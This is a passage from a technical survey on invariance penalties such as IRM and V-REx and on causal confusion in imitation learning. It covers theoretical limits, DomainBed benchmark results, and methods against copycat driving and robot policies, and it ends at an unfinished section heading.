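This works because, in high dimensions, almost every example lies at about the same distance from its mean. With 1,000 independent features of variance 1, that distance is about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$. By the bound in the proof, a ball of radius 39 leaves out fewer than 3 examples in 100 trillion. Only these excluded examples contribute to the penalty, so it is practically zero, and no realistic dataset would contain one of them. If a new environment's means are slightly more than 39 units from all the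 old ones, a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations in each feature, almost every example falls outside the balls. The predictor then behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is wrong on about 97% of inputs if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough.

The theorem extends to V-REx and similar penalties. It shows that a low penalty in training cannot guarantee invariance elsewhere, because the penalty depends only on the model's behaviour on the training data. It does not show that gradient descent finds a predictor that has a low penalty in training but is not invariant elsewhere. To behave this way, a network would have to learn to detect whether an input was near its training data and switch rules accordingly. On Coloured MNIST, where the relationship between colour and label reverses at test time, networks trained with a penalty did much better than those trained without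 one. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Demonstrations from different kitchens might overlap very little, but those from two drivers on the same road would overlap a great deal.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement in this setting. Training environments that covered all possible conditions would rule out their predictor, but ordinary training should then do equally well. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because coverage can be very uneven. In the Coloured MNIST calculation, the third environment, with random colours, held 5% of the images, which was too few to change the solution found by ordinary training but enough for the penalty to detect colour.

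A relationship that is constant across training environments may change in unseen ones, depending on how the environments vary. Kamath and colleagues describe environments by a numerical setting, such as the reliability of colour, and ask when a relationship that is constant over part of the range remains constant over all of it. They construct a family of environments that changes continuously, in which a relationship holds over the first quarter of the range and breaks afterwards, so even infinitely many training environments from that quarter would not reveal the break. The relationship is guaranteed to remain constant if the probabilities are analytic functions of the setting, which means roughly that their behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. Reversing the reliability of colour meets this condition, but moving a robot from a laboratory to a warehouse may not.

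### Zero loss means zero penalty

A model that fits its training data perfectly has no penalty, whichever features it uses. For squared loss, the derivative in IRMv1 is

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[(w f(x)-y)^2\right]\right|_{w=1}=2\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[(f(x)-y)\,f(x)\right]$$

If $f(x)=y$ for every training example, the first bracket on the right is always zero, so the derivative is zero in every environment. More generally, zero is the lowest possible loss, so rescaling the output cannot reduce it in any environment. The variance penalty in V-REx is also zero, because the risks are all zero and therefore equal. The Fishr penalty is zero because every example's gradient is zero.

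The logistic loss used in classification never reaches zero, but the penalty shrinks quickly as the model becomes confident. If the model classifies every example correctly with a log-odds score of 5, the derivative that the penalty squares has a magnitude of about 0.03. At a score of 10 the magnitude is about 0.0005, so even a penalty weight of 10,000 adds only 0.002 to the objective.

This is a serious problem for large networks, which can memorise their training sets. On Coloured MNIST, a network that memorised every label, including the flipped ones, would have zero penalty whatever mix of colour, shape and image-specific detail it relied on. The network in the original experiment was far from memorising the labels, reaching about 87% training accuracy under ordinary training. A penalty can still influence a large network early in training, while its errors are substantial. Once the network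 reaches zero training loss, the objective no longer favours the intended rule over the memorised one.

Nearly deterministic demonstrators create the problem even when the policy doesn't memorise its training data. If a driver brakes at every red light and nowhere else, and the dashboard indicator works perfectly, the traffic-light rule and the indicator rule both have zero loss in every environment. Behaviour cloning is especially prone to this because teams usually select consistent demonstrators and discard failed attempts, which removes the label noise that the Coloured MNIST result depended on.

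Consistent demonstrations also help in ordinary training without an invariance penalty, as Li (2026) derives in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*. The model has one intended input and one cue, each $+1$ or $-1$, and is trained using logistic loss with a small penalty on large weights. If the intended input is always right and the cue only sometimes is, training puts some weight on the cue but more on the intended input, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. If the intended input is noisy, training switches to the cue as soon as the cue is right more often than the intended input, averaged over the training environments.

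A shortcut can be an advantage in a new environment if the shift is mild. In one of Li's examples, the intended input is right 77.5% of the time, and the cue is right 90% of the time in training. If the cue is right only 35% of the time in the new environment, a classifier that follows it has a 65% error rate. If the cue is right 85% of the time, the error rate is 15%, compared with 22.5% for the intended rule. The model's reassuring results should be applied to policies with caution, because the model is given the intended feature directly. A network has to extract the state of a traffic light from pixels, and may learn an easier cue first.

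### The information-bottleneck repair

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that invariance alone is insufficient when the intended features contain all the information about the label, even for linear classifiers. They propose adding an information bottleneck, a constraint on how much information the representation keeps about the input.

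Suppose the intended feature $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and always equals the label, while a cue $c$, also $+1$ or $-1$, agrees with it 85% of the time. The score $z+c/2$ has the correct sign on every training example, so no classifier makes fewer errors in any training environment, and invariance gives no reason to remove $c$. If the cue later becomes five times as large, for instance because a warning light is much brighter, its contribution grows to 2.5 and outweighs $z$. The bottleneck favours $z$ alone, because both scores classify the training data perfectly but $z$ carries less information. If both values of $z$ are equally common, $z$ carries 1 bit, whereas $z+c/2$ takes four values and carries about 1.6 bits.

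According to Ahuja and colleagues, combining a form of this constraint with invariance addresses the key failures where the intended features are fully informative, and retains the earlier success where they are not. The proof depends on restricting how the data may shift. They show that success under new conditions is impossible in linear classification without much stronger restrictions than linear regression needs. A simple case suggests why. If demonstrators brake for obstacles 5 metres away and not for obstacles 15 metres away, any threshold between those distances fits the data, so the recordings don't determine what to do at 8 metres. In a noiseless linear regression, two points would be enough to fix the line.

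The repair also works only when the cue adds information to a representation that is already sufficient without it. A perfect dashboard indicator could instead replace the traffic light in the representation, because both carry the same information about braking. Limiting the amount of information then cannot favour the light over the indicator.

### When the correct predictor is not invariant

In all the examples so far, the intended features kept a constant relation to the label, but the penalty failed to single them out. In other problems, that relation changes. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) classifies problems by how the data arise. It assumes that a hidden common cause links the label to spurious factors, such as the lighting in a clinic, and that environments differ only in the distribution of this common cause.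 Exactly three families of causal structure fit these assumptions.

| Structure | Example | Constant across environments | Is one predictor best everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded descendant: the hidden cause affects the label only through the intended features | Predicting disease from medical tests at different hospitals | The label, given the intended features | Yes |
| Anti-causal: the label causes the intended features | Detecting eye disease in retinal photographs | The intended features, given the label | Not usually, unless one corrects for how common each label is |
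| Confounded outcome: the hidden cause also affects the label directly | Predicting whether readers find a product review helpful | The distribution of the intended features | Not without further assumptions |

The anti-causal case shows how a correct feature can look unstable. Suppose a shape reading agrees with the label 75% of the time, whichever label is true. A reading of $+1$ is then correct 25% of the time where 10% of the labels are $+1$, and 96% of the time where 90% are. The shape reading is equally accurate in both cases, but the probability that the label is $+1$ given a reading of $+1$ depends on how common that label is.

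Wang and Veitch tested this in the two-input version of Coloured MNIST. They varied the proportion of each label across four training environments and kept shape's accuracy at 75%. IRMv1 then failed to discard colour. Its accuracy in the test environment, where colour usually indicates the wrong label, was about 42% (calculated from the reported outputs), compared with 75% for the shape rule. Reweighting the examples so that every environment had the same mix of labels restored the shape rule.

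Another experiment made the label proportions unequal by changing how often each shape appeared, while shape determined the label with the same 25% noise. Plain IRMv1 learned the shape rule. Reweighting by label here made the relation between shape and label vary across environments, and the reweighted method learned to output 0 for every input. Whether to reweight therefore depends on why the labels are unbalanced, which cannot be determined from the proportions alone.

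For imitation, the favourable structure applies if demonstrators respond to the recorded scene by the same rule everywhere and the sites differ only in which scenes occur. A demonstrator who also responds to something unrecorded, such as a spoken instruction or a sound behind the car, may create the confounded-outcome structure. There may then be no single policy based on the recordings that is best in every environment. Balancing rare actions can also cause problems. Oversampling braking frames separately at each site, so that all sites have the same share, reweights the data by label and may destroy a relation that was constant across sites in the raw recordings.

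Invariance also does not guarantee usefulness. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which has a constant relation to the label when used alone. IRM selects $x_2$ because it is slightly more informative in the training environments. In new environments, $x_2$ is zero more often. In the extreme case where it is always zero, the predictor is still invariant, but its loss rises to that of always answering 0, while $x_1$ remains as informative as before.

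### Unequal noise under V-REx

In the regression example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, V-REx charged the correct predictor because the noise in $Y$ differed between environments. That charge shrinks steadily as the predictor shifts a share $k$ of its reliance from the cause to the effect:

$$f=(1-k)X_1+kX_2,\qquad R^e=(1-k)^2\,n_e+k^2$$

where $n_e$ is the variance of the noise in $Y$, 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The V-REx penalty is $25(1-k)^4$. It is largest for the correct predictor and falls to zero when the model relies entirely on the effect. Ordinary training sets $k$ to about 0.94, and any positive penalty weight moves it closer to 1. Among these predictors, IRMv1 gives zero penalty only to $k=0$, the correct one.

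The variance penalty rises for the correct rule because a policy that relies only on the causes of a demonstrator's actions cannot remove the error due to the demonstrator's unpredictability. If one driver steers smoothly and another weaves, a policy that responds only to the road has larger errors on the driver who weaves. A policy that also reads the steering angle from a dial has nearly equal errors on both drivers, so its penalty is lower.

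*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) derives a more general version of the effect by expanding the V-REx penalty for a single feature with weight $\beta$. The expansion contains a term proportional to $-\operatorname{Cov}_e(L_{0,e},c_e)\,\beta$, where $L_{0,e}$ is the loss from always answering 0 in environment $e$ and $c_e$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the target there. If the feature is most predictive in the environments where this baseline loss is highest, the penalty falls as the weight rises from zero, which pushes the model toward using a feature it had ignored.

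### How much of a shortcut survives

Designers often treat the penalty weight as a dial that removes shortcuts if they turn it far enough. Wang and colleagues find that this is true of some penalties and false of others. They study a model in which a feature's influence on the output is the product of two trained numbers, one for how strongly the model extracts the feature and one for how much the output depends on it. Some penalties act on the extraction itself. Others act only on the product, which is much smaller than either factor when both are near zero. With squared loss and ordinary weight decay, the influence that remains after training is

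$$B=\frac{\max\left(0,\ a-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\right)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

In this formula, $a$ is how well the feature predicts the target in training, $\gamma$ is how much it varies between environments, $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, and $m$ is the curvature of the loss. $\lambda_2$ is the weight of a penalty on extraction, and $\lambda_4$ is the weight of a penalty on the product.

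In one example, Wang and colleagues use $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$. Without a penalty, the influence is 0.133. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 1.05 removes it. Raising $\lambda_4$ to 10 reduces it to 0.024, and raising it to 100 reduces it to 0.003, but no finite value brings it to zero. Penalties that match the average features of the environments behave like $\lambda_2$. Fishr behaves like $\lambda_4$, as does V-REx if the environments have equal baseline losses. IRMv1 also behaves like $\lambda_4$ for weak features, but can respond erratically at large weights. This is consistent with IRM and V-REx losing a few points of accuracy on Coloured MNIST when colour reversed.

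Matching average features can remove a feature only if its average differs between environments, so it cannot remove colour on Coloured MNIST, where the average colour is the same in each environment. A related method, the environment-classifier penalty, trains a representation from which a classifier cannot predict the environment the data came from. In these experiments, its results varied considerably with the random starting point.

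The formula is exact only for the small model, but Wang and colleagues saw the same qualitative patterns in ordinary neural networks, including on a task based on MNIST images. They also found that the penalty began to damage stable features at a lower strength with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples look like real instability. The controls that removed the shortcut and preserved the stable features throughout the tested range used each feature's true sensitivity to the environment, which a designer would not normally know.

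Another experiment by Wang and colleagues reverses the combined-cue problem that Rosenfeld and colleagues described. Two features shift between environments in opposite directions, so their combination is stable and useful. A penalty applied to each feature separately destroys the combination, while one that accounts for how the features shift together preserves it. In the example of colour and background, the same pattern in the training data was misleading because the two cues only happened to balance in the environments sampled. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of environments does not determine the true sensitivities without further assumptions about causes or structure.

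## Image benchmarks: penalties against ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several environments, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and tuning procedures. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested fourteen methods on a common suite called DomainBed. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and IRM and V-REx both scored slightly below it. Both authors had helped invent IRM, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

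### A common test

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all but one environment, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. For each method and left-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. The penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 for IRM and V-REx. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. Except on the two datasets of digits, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

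The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Reliability of colour | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
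| PACS | Style (photo, art, cartoon, sketch) | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | Style | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 |

Most of the penalties' deficit came from DomainNet, which has 345 classes and more than half a million images. Without it, all three methods averaged between 70.6 and 71.0. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, had the highest overall average, 67.5. The environment-classifier penalty reached 66.1. No improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. The choice of network mattered more than the method, and replacing an 18-layer network with the 50-layer one improved ordinary training by 3.7 points.

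### Why model selection decides the result

Choosing among the 20 trained models requires a guess about how future data will relate to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose. The usual one measures accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and tests on it. The third uses images from the test environment, which they included as a reference point but don't consider a valid way to compare methods.

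The Coloured MNIST experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues corresponds to the case where the hidden environment reverses the colours. The table shows the accuracy for that case, then the average over all seven datasets.

| Images used to choose settings | Reversed colours: ordinary / IRM / V-REx | All datasets: ordinary / IRM / V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training environments | 10.0 / 10.2 / 10.2 | 66.6 / 65.4 / 65.6 |
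| Each training environment in turn | 10.0 / 23.1 / 10.1 | 63.2 / 62.0 / 60.6 |
| From the test environment | 28.7 / 58.5 / 55.2 | 68.7 / 66.9 / 68.2 |

On held-out images from the two training environments, a network that predicts from colour alone scores about 85%, ten points more than one that recognises every digit correctly and ignores colour. So if a strong penalty stops a network from using colour, validation on these images favours a model trained with a weak penalty instead. The selected networks scored about 10% in the test environment, the score expected from predicting by colour alone.

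Leaving out one training environment doesn't solve the problem, because only one remains for training. V-REx then has no differences to penalise, and colour still predicts the label well in the environment left out. IRM's higher score of 23.1 has a standard error of 10.7 over the three repetitions, so it is weak evidence of an advantage.

This procedure can also do harm. When the reversed environment was one of the two used for training, networks given ordinary training scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A network trained on either environment alone would learn to rely on its colours and fail badly on the other, so the procedure probably selected settings with which the network learned almost nothing.

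Tuning on the test environment makes the penalties look useful, but a designer who has labelled images from that environment could train on them instead. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged about 52% on Coloured MNIST, with 10% under reversed colours and 71.7% and 72.9% in the other two environments. The two higher scores came from training data that included the reversed environment, so the opposite colour correlations nearly cancelled. Tuning needs fewer images than training, so the penalty could still help a designer who has only a small labelled sample.

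If models are instead selected by their penalised loss, their losses may be on different scales, because the penalty weight is one of the settings under comparison. A designer could also require a low penalty on held-out data, but would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. The right amount on Coloured MNIST is about ten points, which the designer could not learn from the training data alone. For such reasons, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete.

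*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 51 saved versions of a network from each of 540 training runs, including runs with IRM and V-REx. The validation images come from the training environments, so any rule that rewards only accuracy on them would still favour networks that rely on colour rather than shape on Coloured MNIST.

### Do the datasets contain the right shift?

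Defenders of the penalties can reply that most of DomainBed does not test what IRM was designed to do. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observed that only Coloured MNIST changes the relation between images and labels. In the other datasets, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they should be labelled. Following earlier work, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) calls the first kind of change correlation shift and the second diversity shift. A classifier trained on photographs may fail on a cartoon horse because the cartoon looks different, without having learned a shortcut that could be detected from the photographs.

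The scores support part of this reply. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM beat ordinary training by about 30 points under reversed colours, and V-REx beat it by 26. On the six other datasets, with settings chosen the same way, ordinary training averaged 70.5, IRM 66.7 and V-REx 68.4. The penalties helped where a known correlation reversed but lowered average accuracy elsewhere. However, the type of shift cannot explain why they failed on Coloured MNIST when validation used only the training environments, since that dataset contained the intended shift. The advantage in that case was only 0.2 points.

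Terra Incognita is a less artificial test, since a classifier could associate a species with the background at a particular camera. With ordinary validation, IRM scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary training, which is within the margin of error. With tuning on the test environment, it scored 2.5 points lower. These results show little sign of a dependable benefit.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question how realistic the datasets are, since anyone wanting to classify cartoons could label a small set of them. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. They limit their negative conclusion to the datasets, networks and tuning procedures they used.

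### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis try to make IRMv1 more sensitive when the training environments are similar. They first prove that if a model's total training loss is at most $\delta$, its squared IRMv1 derivative in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ measures how quickly the derivative can change. The zero-loss problem therefore also affects models whose loss is low but not zero.

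Their remedy adapts an idea from V-REx. Because risk is an average over examples, one can combine the risks from two environments to calculate the risk in a more extreme one. If colour is right 90% and 80% of the time, weights of −1 and 2 give an imaginary environment in which it is right 70% of the time. The IRMv1 penalty cannot be combined in this way because it averages the derivatives before squaring them. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order:

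$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\left[\left|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),y)\right|^2\right]$$

For the colour predictor with a multiplier of 0.7 from the small example, $J_e$ is 0.73 in the 90% environment and 1.27 in the 80% environment. The weights −1 and 2 give 1.82, exactly its value in a 70% environment. The method has two versions:

$$C_{\text{mm}}=\max_{\alpha}\sum_e\alpha_e J_e,\qquad C_{\text{v}}=\sum_e J_e+\gamma\operatorname{Var}(\{J_e\})$$

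The first, mm-IRMv1, uses weights $\alpha_e$ that add up to 1, with none below a chosen limit $\alpha_{\min}$, which can be negative. It penalises the worst imaginary environment within that limit. The second, v-IRMv1, penalises differences in $J_e$ directly.

Unlike the IRMv1 penalty, $J_e$ isn't zero for the shape predictor, which is a disadvantage. The derivatives of individual examples cancelled out in IRMv1, but $J_e$ squares them before combining them, so it is 0.75 in both environments. Extrapolation also cannot create a difference between environments. If colour is right 85% of the time in both, every allowed combination gives the same $J_e$.

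A regression experiment compared IRMv1 with mm-IRMv1 as the two training environments became more alike. The error in the weights on the intended inputs, which would be 0 for the correct model, rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then 1.42 under IRMv1. Under mm-IRMv1 it was 0.22, 0.22 and 1.01. The improvement is large in the middle case, but neither method recovered the intended rule when the environments were most similar. Both errors then exceeded 1, which is the error of a model that gives the intended inputs no weight.

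Yoshida and Slavakis fine-tuned or trained an 18-layer network on four image datasets, including a version of Coloured MNIST with pictures of clothing. They tested on only one environment each for PACS and VLCS. The accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
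| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |

v-IRMv1 scored 1.1 points higher than IRMv1 on average, mostly because of Coloured MNIST. Its advantage over ordinary training came almost entirely from the two coloured datasets, since its average over PACS and VLCS was practically the same as ordinary training's.

Yoshida and Slavakis report more tuning for the new versions than for plain IRMv1. They fixed the main penalty weight at 1,000,000 for the coloured datasets and 1 for the other two, and describe a search only over the new settings, $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\gamma$, with ten values for each. As described, each new version was therefore tried with ten settings and plain IRMv1 with one. For the coloured datasets, they chose models using the test environment. If ten settings were equally good and their scores varied by about 0.5 points, picking the best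 would add around 0.8 points by chance. That is less than the 3.4-point gain on Coloured MNIST but more than the 0.5-point gain on coloured clothing. Using such different penalty weights also assumes that the designer knows which kind of shift to expect.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons on natural images and drawings, IRM has ranged from matching ordinary training to scoring 11 points lower. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found almost no difference. Ordinary training and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS and came within half a point of each other on VLCS and OfficeHome. V-REx showed no consistent improvement either. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained 18-layer network and testing it on the photographs in PACS gave 95.1% with ordinary training and 95.2% with IRM. The experimenters attribute this tie to pretraining on similar photographs, which left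 little room for the training objective to affect accuracy. The network has about 12 million parameters, so this is limited evidence about the much larger pretrained models now used in robot policies.

IRM did much worse in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). It trailed ordinary training by 2.7 points on PACS, 8.4 on OfficeHome, 8.5 on Terra Incognita and 11.0 on DomainNet. On Terra Incognita, ordinary training scored about the same as in DomainBed (47.2% compared with 46.1%), but IRM scored only 38.7%, compared with 47.6% in DomainBed. IRM may be more sensitive to its settings than ordinary training, which would be a practical disadvantage.

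Random errors in the training labels do not restore the advantage. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) lists IRM 1 to 27 points below ordinary training in five comparisons with 25% label noise, using figures from an earlier paper. Errors unrelated to any feature of the image would not create a shortcut, whereas in Coloured MNIST the colours reflected the flipped labels.

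The penalties still do well on the toy problems that motivated them, a contrast that *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) had already drawn. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), ordinary training again failed when the colours reversed, while IRM did much better. The paper's own method matched IRM without environment labels. It learns features for which a shift detector finds no change in distribution over the training data. This could suit demonstrations recorded over a long period without clear divisions between sites or operators, as long as the misleading correlation changes during the recording.

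## Driving and control: policies that copy the previous action

Demonstrations of driving or walking nearly always contain a shortcut, because actions usually change smoothly. A driver's action a tenth of a second ago predicts the current one well, so any input that reveals the previous action, such as a dashboard indicator or a short history of camera frames, can become a spurious feature.

### More information, worse control

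*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number in the input, and comparison policies received random noise in its place. In the games, the previous action was a small symbol on the screen, and comparison policies received the screen without it. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

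All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the scores of policies that weren't given the previous action approached the demonstrator's. Policies that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could read the symbol predicted held-out actions better but played worse. This is causal confusion, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause, and extra information makes it perform worse.

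Dequan Wang, Coline Devin and others had already found the same pattern in a driving simulation based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. When the policy also received the car's past positions, it predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.83 instead of 0.99. But it drove only 54% as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

### Finding the inputs that the demonstrator used

Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs matter. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two inputs the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits about the action, and the added shortcut input carried 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits. The expert's inputs, the car's position and speed, follow from the previous state and action, so the test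 would wrongly discard them along with the shortcut.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* therefore trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random selection of them at each training step and telling the network which ones it had hidden. Three inputs give eight candidate policies, and thirty give over a billion. To choose among them, the experimenters tried two kinds of intervention:

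- They ran candidate policies, recorded each one's total reward, and used linear regression to estimate which inputs raised it.
- They collected situations in which the candidates disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do in them.

Both methods identified the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, and running policies took tens of episodes to do so. DAgger, which asks the expert to label situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar scores in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Running policies removed the harm from the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries were ineffective. The experimenters suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

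The search works best when each input number describes one thing. When the experimenters mixed MountainCar's inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Both kinds of intervention also require a simulator, a safe place to fail or an available expert, whereas a penalty requires only the recordings.

### The policy changes its own inputs

Unlike a digit classifier's answer, a policy's action affects its next input, and this feedback makes imitation harder than classification. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the demonstration has 100 frames, and the driver brakes in the first 50 and accelerates in the rest. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action makes only one mistake, when the light turns green. Once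 the policy is driving, however, it repeats its own last action, so it keeps braking and never sets off.

Wen and colleagues call this tendency to copy the previous action the copycat problem. In the recording, the previous action gives information about the road because the driver looked at the road before choosing it. Once the policy is driving, its previous action reflects only the information that the policy itself extracted from the road.

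Comparing environments is unlikely to expose this shortcut. A competent driver is in control in every recording, so the last action may predict the next one about equally well across sites and drivers. That relationship changes only when the policy takes over. The recordings therefore resemble the version of Coloured MNIST in which colour predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both environments. A more powerful model of the history does not solve the problem either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary training gives such a model no reason to ignore a misleading variable that predicts the recorded action.

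Wen and colleagues trained policies to imitate experts on six simulated robots, hiding the robots' velocities so that a policy needed two consecutive observations to infer motion. To measure copying, they trained another network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. In Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended, and in some cases HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

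### A penalty that already knows the current action

Wen and colleagues' remedy trains three networks against one another:

1. An encoder $E$ turns the recent observations into a representation $e_t$.
2. A decoder $F$ predicts the expert's current action $a_t$ from $e_t$.
3. An adversary $D$ receives $e_t$ together with the correct $a_t$, and tries to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$.
4. The adversary learns to reduce its error, while the encoder learns to increase that error and keep the decoder accurate.

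They also add an information bottleneck, which puts noise into $e_t$ and charges for the information that gets through. With $\mathcal{L}$ for squared error, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the representation before noise is added, $\mathrm{KL}$ is the bottleneck penalty, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are penalty weights. The adversary works like the classifier in an environment-classifier penalty, but predicts the previous action instead of the environment.

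Giving the adversary the current action prevents the penalty from removing useful information. Suppose that braking and accelerating are equally common, and that the action changes in 5% of frames. A representation containing only the correct current action provides 0.71 bits about the previous one, because the two usually agree. An adversary without $a_t$ would penalise this information. An adversary that already has $a_t$ learns nothing more from the representation, so there is no penalty. If the representation contains the previous action instead, it gives this adversary an extra 0.29 bits, which is the uncertainty about when the action changed.

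The table shows average rewards on the six robots, with higher numbers better. "Plain adversary" means one that does not receive the current action.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Bottleneck only | Plain adversary and bottleneck | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2030 | 1629 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1086 | 1780 |
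| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 962 | 1310 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1260 | 795 | 1250 | 1336 |

The full method beat ordinary cloning on all six robots, though only barely on Humanoid. The bottleneck alone accounts for most of the gain on Ant and all of it on HalfCheetah. The adversary mattered most on Hopper, where it worked much better when it received the current action. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries (500,000 on Humanoid) scored at least slightly higher than the full method on every robot.

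On Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck removed nearly all the excess information about the previous action. The policy trained with it had more than ten times the error of ordinary cloning on held-out expert actions, but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Selecting by validation error would therefore favour the ordinary cloned policy, which copies the previous action, much as selecting by validation accuracy on Coloured MNIST favours a model that relies on colour.

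### Penalties without an adversary or environment labels

Adversarial training can be unstable, and a weak adversary may fail to detect information that remains in the representation. Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, keep the same aim but measure the leak directly. They want the representation $\varphi_t$ to satisfy

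$$\varphi_t\perp a_{t-1}\mid a_t$$

which means that, once the expert's current action is known, the representation gives no further information about the previous one. They prove that the policy's own action then has the same property. Their method, past-action leakage regularisation, adds a kernel measure of this dependence to the cloning loss. The measure compares how representations and previous actions occur together, given the current action, with how they would occur if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, it is zero exactly when the condition holds. It needs no second network, and Seo and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed related methods on standard control tasks.

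Object-aware regularisation works on images, without singling out the previous action. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) first trains a network to assign a code to each part of an image, so that similar-looking parts, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to share a code. While training the policy, it selects each code with probability 0.5 and hides every part with a selected code, so the policy cannot rely entirely on one object. The method uses random masking and has no separate penalty term.

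On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, this raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6% of the human level. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, and scores fell in two games, Asterix and Breakout. In the CARLA driving simulator, the success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles.

All these methods require the designer to know something about the nuisance in advance. Wen et al. and Seo et al. both specify it as the previous action. Object-aware regularisation requires only that the nuisance be a visually separate object, such as an indicator light or a scoreboard, so it would not cover motion inferred by comparing two whole frames. Its masking also hides useful objects, including the traffic light, as often as the nuisance, so it spreads the policy's reliance over several objects without determining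 which one is the cause.

### A turn already begun

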